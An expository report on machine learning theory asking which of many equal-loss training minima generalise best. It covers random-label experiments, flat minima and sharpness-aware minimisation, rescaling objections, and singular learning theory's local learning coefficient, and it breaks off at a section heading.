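# Which minimum of a training loss generalises best, and whether learning theory can predict it

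## Many solutions fit the training data equally well

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to answer correctly on inputs outside its training data. The models discussed here are mostly neural networks, which are functions built from simple layers and controlled by many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A large network often has many more parameters than training examples, so a vast number of parameter settings can reproduce the training answers. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that these settings give widely different answers on all other inputs. Training ends at one of them. Researchers have long disagreed about which settings do best on new inputs, and about whether any measurable property can identify them in advance.

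### The terms

The training loss is a model's average error on its training examples, as a function of its parameters. When the answer is a number, the error on one example is typically the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each point is a parameter setting. A minimum is a point from which no small change lowers the loss, and the minima that matter here have a loss at or near zero. Parameter settings with the same training loss are called equal-loss or tied solutions, even when they compute different functions.

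Engineers look for a minimum by gradient descent. They compute the slope of the loss at the current parameters, take a small step downhill, and repeat. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, so each step takes less computation but is somewhat noisy.

The slope is zero at any smooth minimum, so two minima can differ only in finer features. The best known of these is curvature, which is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. A large eigenvalue means the loss climbs steeply in that direction, and a zero eigenvalue means the loss stays constant or changes more slowly than a quadratic would.

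Bayesian statistics describes learning as updating a probability distribution over parameter settings, not as choosing a single setting. The distribution before any data arrive is called the prior. Multiplying the prior at each setting by the probability that setting gives to the training examples, then rescaling so that the total is one, produces the posterior. If the loss is a negative log-probability, two settings with equal training loss have the same multiplier, so the ratio of their posterior densities equals the ratio of their prior densities. The posterior weight of a region of parameter space also depends on the region's volume.

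### Networks that fit random labels

The classical explanation of generalisation depends on the size of the model class, the set of functions that a learner can choose from. If the class is limited enough and there are enough examples, then with high probability every function in it has nearly the same error on the training sample as on new data from the same source, so low training error is good evidence of low error on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews this theory and the experiment that showed how little of it applies to deep networks.

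That experiment comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. A small version of the Inception image classifier, with about 1.65 million parameters, still reached 100% accuracy on the random labels, with unchanged SGD settings and no severe slowdown. The researchers had expected training to fail or at least slow down badly, because random labels give a network nothing to learn. The network's accuracy on test images was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The same network trained the same way on the true labels also reached 100% on the training set, and scored 85.75% on the test images.

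Zhang and colleagues found the same result in other experiments. When they corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, whatever the fraction, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew. The networks also fitted images made of random noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network matched 95.2% of random labels without retuning.

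A network with near-zero training loss can therefore have a test accuracy of 86% if it was trained on real labels, or 10% if it was trained on random ones. The architecture, number of parameters and optimiser were the same in both cases, so none of them alone can explain why the network does well on real labels. The finding also undermines Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of the size of a model class. It is the average degree to which the best function in the class can match random plus-or-minus-one labels. If a network can match nearly all of them, the measure is near its maximum of one, and the resulting guarantee is true but puts no useful limit on test error.

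Memorising turns out to be cheap. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can match any labels whatever on n distinct examples of d input values each. The construction is short:

- Choose a direction in input space along which the n examples fall at n different positions, and sort them by position.
- Give the network n units, each of which outputs zero up to a threshold and rises in proportion beyond it, and place one threshold just below each example.
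- The lowest example activates only the first unit, so some weight on that unit gives the right answer there. The next example activates two units, and the second weight makes up whatever error the first leaves. Continue up the line.

The direction takes d parameters, the thresholds take n, and the weights take another n. For the CIFAR-10 images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the total is 102,352 parameters, about a sixteenth as many as in their small Inception network.

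Practitioners add regularisers when they minimise the training loss, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images. These improve generalisation, but not enough to be the main explanation for it. The Inception network scored 89.05% on test images with both and 85.75% with neither.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from the random-label result that bounds that depend only on the architecture are usually too weak. An informative statement must also take account of something else, such as the norms of the weights, a prior, the geometry of the data or the bias of the algorithm. The result does not show that deep networks cannot generalise, and it does not refute any theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the classical results remain true but that their conditions do not hold for these networks.

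The two Inception networks fitted different labels, so they are not two solutions to one problem. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, compared solutions to the same problem. They first trained ResNet18, another standard image classifier, on randomly labelled and partly blanked-out copies of the CIFAR-10 images. They then trained it from the resulting parameters on the true labels, using plain SGD, until it again classified every training image correctly. Its test accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 84.8% for the same network trained to 100% accuracy on the same labels from an ordinary random start. Test accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points across five ordinary starts, and the bad start is contrived, but the result shows that an ordinary optimiser can reach a solution that fits the true labels perfectly and generalises badly.

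### The smallest example

A model with only two weights can produce exactly this kind of tie. Suppose the correct answer is y = x1, where x1 has mean zero and variance one. The inputs also contain a second feature, x2, which happens to equal x1 throughout training. The model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2.

On the training data, the prediction is (w1 + w2)·x1, so the mean squared error is (w1 + w2 − 1)², which is zero whenever w1 + w2 = 1. These solutions form a straight line in the plane of the two weights, and the training data give no reason to prefer one over another.

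Now let the two features become independent, each still with mean zero and variance one. The error on one example is (w1·x1 + w2·x2 − x1)². On the line, w1 − 1 equals −w2, so this simplifies to w2²·(x2 − x1)². Because the features are independent, (x2 − x1)² averages 2, so the expected error is 2·w2².

| w1 | w2 | Training loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Error with independent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
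| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 and 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 and 0 | 2 |
| −9 | 10 | 0 | 4 and 0 | 200 |

The third solution already does worse than a model that always predicts zero, which would have an error of 1, and the errors of later solutions have no upper limit.

Every solution on the line has the same curvature. The second derivatives of (w1 + w2 − 1)² all equal 2, so the Hessian does not depend on w1 or w2. Its eigenvalues are 4, in the direction where both weights increase equally, and 0, along the line, where one weight increases as the other decreases. Any score computed from the Hessian alone is therefore the same for the perfect solution and the terrible one.

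Zhang and colleagues note that this holds for linear models in general. If the model is a weighted sum of features and has at least as many features as examples, it can fit any labels. The Hessian at a perfect fit then depends only on the inputs and on how sharply the error function curves at the correct answers, not on the weights. The example shows only that curvature cannot always distinguish between solutions that fit the training data equally well. It does not refute any claim about flat minima in neural networks, because networks are not linear in their weights and the curvature of their loss does vary from one minimum to another.

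### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The tie in the example mattered because the source of the data changed. With a small alteration, the same algebra describes a situation in which the source stays the same.

Suppose that x1 and x2 are independent from the outset, each a fair coin that gives +1 or −1, and that the training sample has only three examples. With probability one in eight, x2 equals x1 in all three. The learner then faces the same line of perfect fits, with the same errors of 2·w2² in store, but this time the errors show up on fresh data from the training source itself. The report's two questions are these:

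(a) Among solutions tied on the training sample, which do best on fresh data from the same source?

(b) Among solutions tied on the whole training source, which do best on data from somewhere else?

Practitioners routinely hold out part of their data as a test, which can decide (a). In the coin version, half of all fresh examples have x2 different from x1, and every solution except the perfect one errs on those. The chance that ten held-out examples include none of them is 1 in 1,024. The ResNet18 pair of Liu and colleagues is also a case of (a), and the two networks score 84.8% and 56.0% on the CIFAR-10 test images. But a held-out test only ranks solutions that someone has already found, and it doesn't explain the ranking. A theory of generalisation should predict the ranking from the training data, the solution and the way training reached it.

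A held-out test from the training source cannot settle (b). In the original version of the example, x2 also equals x1 in the held-out data, so every solution on the line has zero error, however many examples are added. Levine makes the same point about networks whose internal mechanisms give the same outputs throughout the training distribution but different outputs outside it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes one such case, a game-playing agent that learned to move right because the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level in training.

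Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make this distinction for language models. In their interpolation regime, many models reach the minimum of the training loss. In their saturation regime, many models also reach the minimum of the test loss. To illustrate saturation, they trained a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules, that the counts match and that no a follows a b. They then gave the model openings that already broke the ordering rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether the completed strings still had matching counts. On average, 43.7% did. Two further models, one given extra training on helpful completions and the other on misleading ones, reached the same minimal test loss but matched the counts at very different rates. An opening that never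 occurs in the source of the strings contributes nothing to the loss, so the loss does not constrain how a model completes it.

In practice, the questions can be hard to separate. If two solutions differ only on inputs that turn up once in a million draws from the training source, the tie between them strictly falls under (a). But a test set of 10,000 examples will contain none of those inputs about 99% of the time.

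### Five views

Theorists have proposed several properties that might pick out the good solutions, and some doubt that any such property will do.

- According to the flat-minima hypothesis, which *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) summarises, the best minima are those where small changes to the parameters barely alter the loss, and the usual gauge is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.
- Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Levine expounds, favours the most degenerate minima, those around which nearly optimal parameters are most plentiful.
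- A third group, whose work Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, holds that the solution with the shortest description generalises best.
- Others look to the training procedure, and hold that networks generalise because SGD tends to reach good solutions and to miss the bad ones.
- Finally, the training data alone may not identify the right solution at all, a possibility that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues raised in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) for models that score equally well on held-out data and behave differently in use.

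Some of these views are compatible. Coarsely rounding the parameters at a flat minimum raises the loss only slightly, so they can be written in fewer bits. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces this link between flatness and short description to early work by Hinton and Zemel and by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber.

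## The view that flat minima generalise best

### Fewer bits for the same fit

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, based a training method on the link between flatness and short description. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space where the error stays roughly constant. The principle of minimum description length favours the model that can be described in the fewest bits. Weights at a flat minimum can be rounded coarsely with little change in the error, so they take fewer bits to describe. By this principle, the flat solution is simpler and should overfit less.

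The number of bits needed to send the trained weights depends on the size of a box around them inside which the network's outputs barely change. For each weight, the sender starts with the interval of values it could take, halves it, sends one bit to identify the half that contains the weight, and repeats until the interval fits inside the box. Doubling the box's width along that weight's axis saves one bit. The total is therefore a constant minus the sum of the logarithms of the box's widths, so the box with the largest volume needs the fewest bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also required that moving to the edge of the box change the outputs equally along every axis, because among boxes of equal volume that shape gives the shortest expected description of the function.

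Their algorithm adds the bit count to the training error and minimises the sum. In one test, networks learned from 200 noisy examples to sort points in a plane into two classes. No method can get below 9.27% error on this task. Ten networks trained the ordinary way ended on average 1.2 percentage points above that limit. Ten networks with the same starting weights, trained by the new algorithm, ended 0.08 points above it, with all but one hidden unit switched off. The experiment is dated, since the networks had only 20 hidden units, but researchers still use the argument.

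### Measures of sharpness

Later work mostly replaced the box with simpler numbers. At a minimum, a small displacement ε of the parameters raises the loss by about ½·εᵀHε, where H is the Hessian. Four measures are common:

- The largest eigenvalue of H is the curvature in the steepest direction.
- The trace of H is the sum of its eigenvalues, and so the total curvature over all directions.
- The worst-case rise is the largest increase in loss within a distance ρ of the minimum. For small ρ it is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue.
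- The average rise is the mean increase when every parameter receives independent random noise of variance σ². For small σ it is about ½σ² times the trace.

A minimum with one very steep direction and a million level directions is sharp by the worst-case measure but may be quite flat by the average measure.

### Large and small batches

The best-known early evidence from deep networks comes from experiments on batch size. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training data, until the loss stopped improving. Average training accuracy was above 98% for every network at both batch sizes. They then searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss and recorded the rise as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution.

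| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
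| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

The sharper network did worse in all six pairs, but the size of the difference in sharpness was a poor guide to the size of the difference in accuracy. The MNIST solutions differed in sharpness by a factor of about 170 and in accuracy by 0.2 points, while the shallow CIFAR-100 solutions differed by a factor of nine and by 3.1 points. Around the large-batch minima, the loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, around 5% of the whole space, and was fairly level in most other directions.

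Keskar and colleagues attributed the pattern to the noise of small batches, which pushes the parameters out of narrow basins until they reach one wide enough to hold them. But batch size also changes the number of updates. On the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a batch of 256 allows about 195 updates per pass through the data, while a batch containing a tenth of the images allows ten. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) reports that longer training can close the accuracy gap. According to a survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later experiments found that the gap came from the small number of updates and eliminated it by adapting that number. With a suitably scaled and gradually raised learning rate, ImageNet training lost no accuracy at batch sizes up to 8,192. So large batches need not harm generalisation, and the six pairs cannot show that sharpness caused the lower accuracy,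 because more than sharpness differed within each pair.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Better evidence comes from changing the objective so that it asks for flatness directly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced a method, SAM for short, that looks for weights w whose whole neighbourhood has low loss:

minimise over w: [ the maximum of L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ ] + λ‖w‖²

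Here L is the training loss, ρ is the radius of the neighbourhood and λ sets the strength of weight decay. Finding the true maximum at every step would take too long, so SAM approximates it with a two-step update:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights and move uphill a distance ρ, to w + ρ·g/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at that higher point, go back to w, and take an ordinary downhill step from w with the new gradient.

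In a one-dimensional valley with loss ½hw², for example, where h is the curvature, the ordinary gradient at a positive w is hw, and the gradient at the displaced point w + ρ is hw + hρ. Near the bottom of the valley, the extra term makes each step overshoot by about hρ times the learning rate. This overshoot grows with the curvature, so the parameters settle less easily in a narrow valley than in a wide one.

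Foret and colleagues tested SAM on image classifiers that other researchers had already tuned heavily. Each SAM update needs two gradient computations, so they let ordinary SGD train for up to twice as many passes and used the best score it reached. They averaged five runs per setting. SAM cut the test error of a WideResNet from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. It cut the error of a larger network, PyramidNet, from 19.7% to 14.6% on CIFAR-100. These are substantial gains on fresh data from the same source, the subject of question (a).

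It is less clear whether flatness produces SAM's gains. The theorem that motivates SAM is a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee explained with the shortest-description view. It limits the expected loss on new data to the worst nearby training loss plus a term that increases with ‖w‖²/ρ², so the bound does not rank solutions by sharpness alone. Two experimental findings also fit poorly with flatness as the explanation. SAM's second step omits some second-order terms of the true gradient, and performance got worse when Foret and colleagues restored them. SAM also works better when each processor computes a separate uphill move from its share of the batch, although this approximates the worst nearby value of the full training loss less closely.

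Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, give the most explicit account of how SAM's settings control curvature. They call a minimum with zero loss linearly stable if, when SAM starts close to it, the expected loss stays within a constant multiple of its starting value. For batch size b, learning rate η, perturbation radius ρ and a bound Γ on the average size of the gradient, they prove that the largest Hessian eigenvalue at such a minimum is at most the cube root of bΓ/(2ρη²). Doubling ρ lowers this bound by about 21%. The proof assumes squared loss, a model that is linear near the minimum, and gradient noise aligned with the curvature in a particular way. In 900 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a larger ρ went with a smaller top eigenvalue, but test accuracy could fall once ρ became too large, so flatter minima sometimes generalised worse.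 Deng and Pang also cite Wen, Li and Ma (2023), who found that minimising sharpness cannot alone account for SAM's benefits.

### The same function with two curvatures

The most damaging objection is that many parameter settings compute the same function but differ in sharpness. For example, let f(x) = a·b·x be a model with weights a and b, let the target be x, and let x have mean zero and variance one. The mean squared error is (ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. At these minima, the second derivatives are 2b² with respect to a, 2a² with respect to b, and 2 for the mixed term. One eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero, so the largest eigenvalue equals the trace, 2(a² + b²).

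| a | b | Function | Hessian trace | Loss after adding 0.1 to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | 4 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.5 | x | 8.5 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.1 | x | 200.02 | 1 |

All three settings give the same output for every input, so they generalise identically, even though the last is 50 times as sharp as the first.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues proved the general version in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). Their networks use rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one unchanged. Multiplying a unit's input by a positive factor α therefore multiplies its output by α, so multiplying all the weights in one layer by α and dividing those in the next by α leaves the network's function unchanged. Applied to any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, this rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

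Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region does not help, because it makes all minima equally flat. Dinh and colleagues showed that in a network with one hidden layer, the connected low-loss region around every minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. In the two-weight model, this region is a strip along the curve ab = 1. The strip narrows in proportion to 1/a as a grows, which is too slow for its area to be finite.

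The older bit-counting argument holds up better in the two-weight model. Multiplying a by ten and dividing b by ten makes Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box ten times wider along one axis and ten times narrower along the other, so the total number of bits stays the same. But with n1 weights in one layer and n2 in the next, rescaling by α multiplies the volume by α to the power n1 − n2, so the number of bits changes whenever the layers have different numbers of weights.

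The objection refutes any claim that good generalisation requires low curvature, measured in raw weights. But it does not show that training ever reaches the rescaled weights. Sharpness could still correlate with test error among networks trained in the same way, and comparisons across many networks can test whether it does.

### Measuring perturbations relative to the weights

One repair is to perturb each weight in proportion to its size. Multiplying a by 1 + u and b by 1 + v changes their product to ab(1 + u)(1 + v). When ab = 1, the rise in loss depends only on u and v, so every row of the table gets the same score. Kwon and colleagues (2021) used this idea in ASAM, a variant of SAM. Deng and Pang describe its neighbourhood as wider for large parameters than for small ones. Keskar and colleagues had earlier let each weight w vary in proportion to |w| + 1, but the added 1 prevents their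 measure from being invariant to rescaling. With their larger box, (10, 0.1) is about nine times as sharp as (1, 1) by this measure, compared with 50 times by the trace.

An invariant score need not pick out the best solution. In the earlier example, two features agree throughout training, and every pair of weights with w1 + w2 = 1 fits the training data perfectly. If the score is the top curvature under relative perturbations, it equals 2(w1² + w2²). It is lowest, at 1, for (0.5, 0.5), which has an error of 0.5 once the features differ. The pair (1, 0), which then has no error, scores 2, the same as (0, 1), which has an error of 2. The score does penalise (−9, 10), which scores 362.

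Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, multiplies the curvature by the scale of a layer's weights. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines the version for the last layer of a classifier. That layer multiplies each class's weight vector by a feature vector h to get a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The exact relative flatness for one example is ‖h‖² times the variance of the class weight vectors, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. Researchers have instead used a simpler upper bound, ‖W‖²·‖h‖²·(1 − Σp²), where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights in the layer and the p are the predicted probabilities.

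Adding the same vector to every class's weights can change the bound but not the exact quantity. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so this shift changes no prediction. It also leaves the variance unchanged, but it changes ‖W‖². For example, two classes with weights 0 and 0.693 and a single feature equal to 1 have probabilities of one third and two thirds, an exact value of 0.107 and a bound of 0.214. Adding 10 to both weights raises the bound to about 95 but leaves the probabilities and the exact value unchanged. Opazo proves that such shifts can make the bound arbitrarily large, and that subtracting the average weight vector from each class's weights gives the lowest bound that any shift can reach.

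This matters because Han and colleagues (2025) had trained networks with the bound as a penalty term to test whether flatness causes generalisation. Opazo took 45 pairs of models with matching predictions, shifted one model in each pair to make its bound 100 times as high, and gave both the same single training step. With the uncorrected bound in the objective, the two models in every pair made different predictions after that step. In each of five CIFAR-10 networks, at least one predicted probability changed by 0.99 or more. With the corrected bound, the predictions in each pair still matched to within numerical precision. The shift was deliberately extreme. In the same five networks after ordinary training, without the shift, the uncorrected bound began only 10 to 12% above the corrected one. The correction deals with only this one symmetry, and in the arithmetic models where Opazo measured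 it, the corrected bound was still more than 100 times the exact value. In longer CIFAR-10 runs, including the uncorrected bound in the objective lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average, and accuracy recovered after the bound was removed. Opazo concludes that these runs do not settle whether relative flatness is necessary for generalisation.

Walter and colleagues (2026) used the same bound to guarantee that small changes to an input cannot raise the loss by much. Opazo constructs a case where the loss rises by over 210 times the guaranteed limit. The guarantee fails because its derivation assumes that if the average slope is zero, the slope on every example is zero.

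### Counting directions instead of adding up curvature

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, still use the Hessian but summarise it by its soft rank, which is the sum of h/(h + λ) over the eigenvalues h, where λ is the strength of weight decay. A direction adds nearly one to the sum if its curvature is far above λ, and nearly zero if it is far below. The soft rank is therefore roughly the number of directions in which the data determine the parameters, and a minimum counts as flat when that number is small.

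The two-weight model shows how this answers the objection from Dinh and colleagues. With λ = 0.01, the soft rank is 0.998 at (1, 1) and 0.99995 at (10, 0.1). As λ goes to zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank, which is 1 at both settings and doesn't change under rescaling. Shoham and colleagues add that with weight decay the two settings no longer have equal loss, because the penalty on a² + b² is 50 times as high at (10, 0.1).

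Their main theorem links the soft rank to the generalisation gap, the expected loss on new data minus the training loss. For a large number n of examples, the expected gap is at most the soft rank divided by n. A soft rank of 500 with 10,000 examples would give at most 0.05. If the best weights stay bounded as weight decay vanishes, the bound becomes an equality up to a term proportional to the weight decay. Several conditions apply:

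- The loss is a negative log-probability from a standard family, which includes the usual classification losses.
- The model is calibrated at the solution, so that answers it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time.
- The model's errors and its uncertainty are uncorrelated with the first and second derivatives of its outputs.
- The trained weights converge to a single best setting as the data grow.

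The last of these is a serious restriction, since we must choose among many settings that fit equally well. Without calibration, the estimate needs an extra factor, roughly the ratio of the model's squared error to its own uncertainty. We cannot estimate that factor from an overfitted network's training data, because it goes to zero on the training set and becomes very large on new data if the model is confidently wrong.

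Shoham and colleagues trained three small architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), varying the training set size, weight decay, batch size and learning rate. They ranked the networks by each measure and by the gap, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. They approximated the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, a common substitute. The soft rank scored 0.84, the trace 0.28 and the largest eigenvalue 0.08. The soft rank may have scored higher partly because it includes the weight decay λ, which the experimenters varied, while the other two measures do not. Still, the trace and the largest eigenvalue, the two most familiar measures of sharpness, did poorly on networks that nobody had deliberately rescaled.

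### The flattest solutions of all

Rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp, but it can flatten it only up to a point. In the two-weight model, a² + b² is at least 2 when ab = 1, so the trace cannot fall below 4. If the lowest reachable trace is higher for solutions that generalise badly than for those that generalise well, the flattest solutions could still be ones that generalise well. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, prove that this happens in one family of problems.

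Their data come from a multi-index model, in which the label depends only on a high-dimensional input's position along a few fixed directions. The inputs are Gaussian, the number of examples n equals the input dimension, and the learner is a two-layer network with at least n hidden units. They measure flatness by the trace, after rescaling each solution to make it as flat as possible. Some solutions fit the training data perfectly with hidden weights that hardly align with the true directions, and these predict badly. For ReLU networks, the trace of such a solution is at least about √n times the lowest possible for a perfect fit. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

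That result does not rule out other kinds of bad solution among the flattest, but a further theorem does under stricter assumptions. It assumes that the target is a sum of functions that each depend on one direction, that a network of the same type can approximate the target very closely, and that the standard deviation of the label noise falls faster than 1/n. Under these assumptions, every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the lowest possible has an error on new data that shrinks towards the minimum as n grows.

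The theorem covers only solutions whose trace is near the minimum. Among solutions with a larger trace, a sharper one may generalise better than a flatter one, and the proof doesn't show that SGD or SAM reaches the flattest solutions. The result also depends on assumptions about the data. Wen and colleagues (2023) and Schliserman and colleagues (2025) give counterexamples in which a flattest solution generalises badly, the first with inputs of plus or minus one and the second with inputs of zero or one. Vardhan and colleagues argue that both counterexamples depend on these discrete inputs and would be very unlikely with Gaussian inputs. In their simulations, with 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units, the flattest solution generalised for targets that depend on a single direction with every activation they tried except ReLU, although the theorem covers ReLU and that simulation had no label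 noise.

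## The view that degenerate minima generalise best

Singular learning theory studies how fast the volume of low-loss parameter space around a minimum shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with his students and collaborators over about twenty years, and researchers later applied it to neural networks.

Filan (2024) interviewed one of those researchers, Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne, in *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Murfet explained that the standard theorems of Bayesian statistics assume that different parameters give different probability distributions, and that any small change to the parameters changes the distribution. Under these assumptions, the posterior becomes bell-shaped around the best parameters as data accumulate. Neural networks violate both assumptions, for example because ReLU layers can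 be rescaled. Murfet finds this example uninteresting because it exists everywhere in parameter space. Singular learning theory is mainly about degeneracies that only some solutions have.

A network with one hidden unit, which computes b·tanh(a·x), shows the difference. Suppose first the correct answer is always zero. Then every pair of weights with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect, and these pairs form a cross in the plane. At the centre of the cross, either a or b can change freely, but not both at once. Now suppose the correct answer is tanh(x). The only perfect solutions are then (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and any small move away from either raises the loss. So the weights of the same network can vary more without raising the loss when the task is simpler.

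### The local learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, define the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, by the law that this volume follows as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The loss in this definition is the population loss, the average over the whole training source rather than over one sample. The whole number m is the multiplicity, which is 1 in most of the examples below. When m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so locating a parameter inside the smaller region takes λ more bits.

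| Loss near the minimum | Low-loss volume shrinks as | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| u² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| u⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| u² + v² | ε | 1 |
| u², with a second parameter v that has no effect | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| u²v⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, the LLC is half the number of parameters. Murfet gives the example of a model with ten parameters whose loss is a sum of eight squares. Its LLC is 4, because moving in the other two directions doesn't change the loss. One can therefore read twice the LLC as an effective number of parameters, and a lower LLC means a more degenerate minimum. For the single tanh unit, the LLC is 1/2 if the correct answer is zero and 1 if it is tanh(x).

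The LLC does not change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Near the minimum, such a change multiplies volumes by factors that lie between two positive constants, which can alter the constant in front of ε^λ but not the exponent λ. The rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues therefore does not apply to the LLC. In the two-weight model a·b·x, the LLC is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the curvature at the two points differs.

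### Free energy

The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its posterior weight before normalisation. With n examples, that weight is

Z = ∫ prior(w) · e^(−n·L(w)) dw

where L is a negative log-probability. The exponential is tiny wherever the loss exceeds its minimum L* by much more than 1/n. So Z is roughly e^(−n·L*) times the volume of the parameters within 1/n of the minimum, and by the volume law this shrinks as n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's expansion:

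F ≈ n·L* + λ·log n

The formula also has two smaller corrections, −(m−1)·log log n and a term that stays bounded as n grows. For a model without degeneracy, λ is half the number of parameters, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models. Watanabe's proof requires that the loss be analytic, meaning that a power series can represent it near each point, and that the examples be drawn independently from a single source.

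If two regions have the same minimum loss, the first terms cancel, and the ratio of the second region's posterior weight to the first's is n^(λ1−λ2) times a constant. The relative weight of the more degenerate region, which has the lower LLC, therefore grows with the amount of data.

A model with one parameter w and loss w²(1−w)⁴ has zero loss at w = 0 and at w = 1. Near w = 0 the loss is close to w², so the LLC is 1/2. Near w = 1 it is close to (1−w)⁴, so the LLC is 1/4. With a uniform prior over an interval that extends well past both points, the integral of e^(−n·loss) around w = 0 is about √(π/n), or 0.0177 for n = 10,000 examples. Around w = 1 it is about 1.81/n^(1/4), or 0.181, so the posterior puts roughly ten times as much weight there. With 100 million examples, the ratio is about 100 to 1.

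When the losses differ, the region with the lowest free energy can change as the number of examples, n, grows. For example, one region might have an LLC of 4 and another an LLC of 5 but a loss lower by 0.01. Ignoring the constants, the second region has the lower free energy once 0.01·n exceeds log n, which happens at about 650 examples. At around that number, the posterior shifts from being mostly on the simpler, less accurate solution to being mostly on the more accurate one. Murfet calls such shifts phase transitions. He and his colleagues found four or five distinct stages in the training of transformers with about three million parameters, mostly without visible steps in the loss curve. But he told Filan that applying the theory of Bayesian learning to SGD training has no rigorous justification, and that nobody yet knows whether the picture applies to very large models.

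### The expected error

A Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. Its expected loss on the next example equals the expected rise in free energy from adding that example. Since log(n + 1) − log n is about 1/n, the expansion gives an expected loss of

L* + λ/n

with a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/n. Foré, in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, cites the corresponding theorem from Watanabe's book. It applies when the model can represent the true distribution, and the error is then the average gap between the true distribution and the learner's prediction. Foré compares the LLC with the VC dimension, a classical measure of the size of a class of classifiers, but notes that λ/n describes the average case and not only the worst.

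For the tanh unit with 1,000 examples, the expected excess loss is about 0.0005 if the target function is zero and 0.001 if it is tanh(x). The theory's main argument for degeneracy is that excess loss depends on how many parameters the task requires, so a very large network can have a small expected excess loss.

### Where degeneracy and flatness disagree

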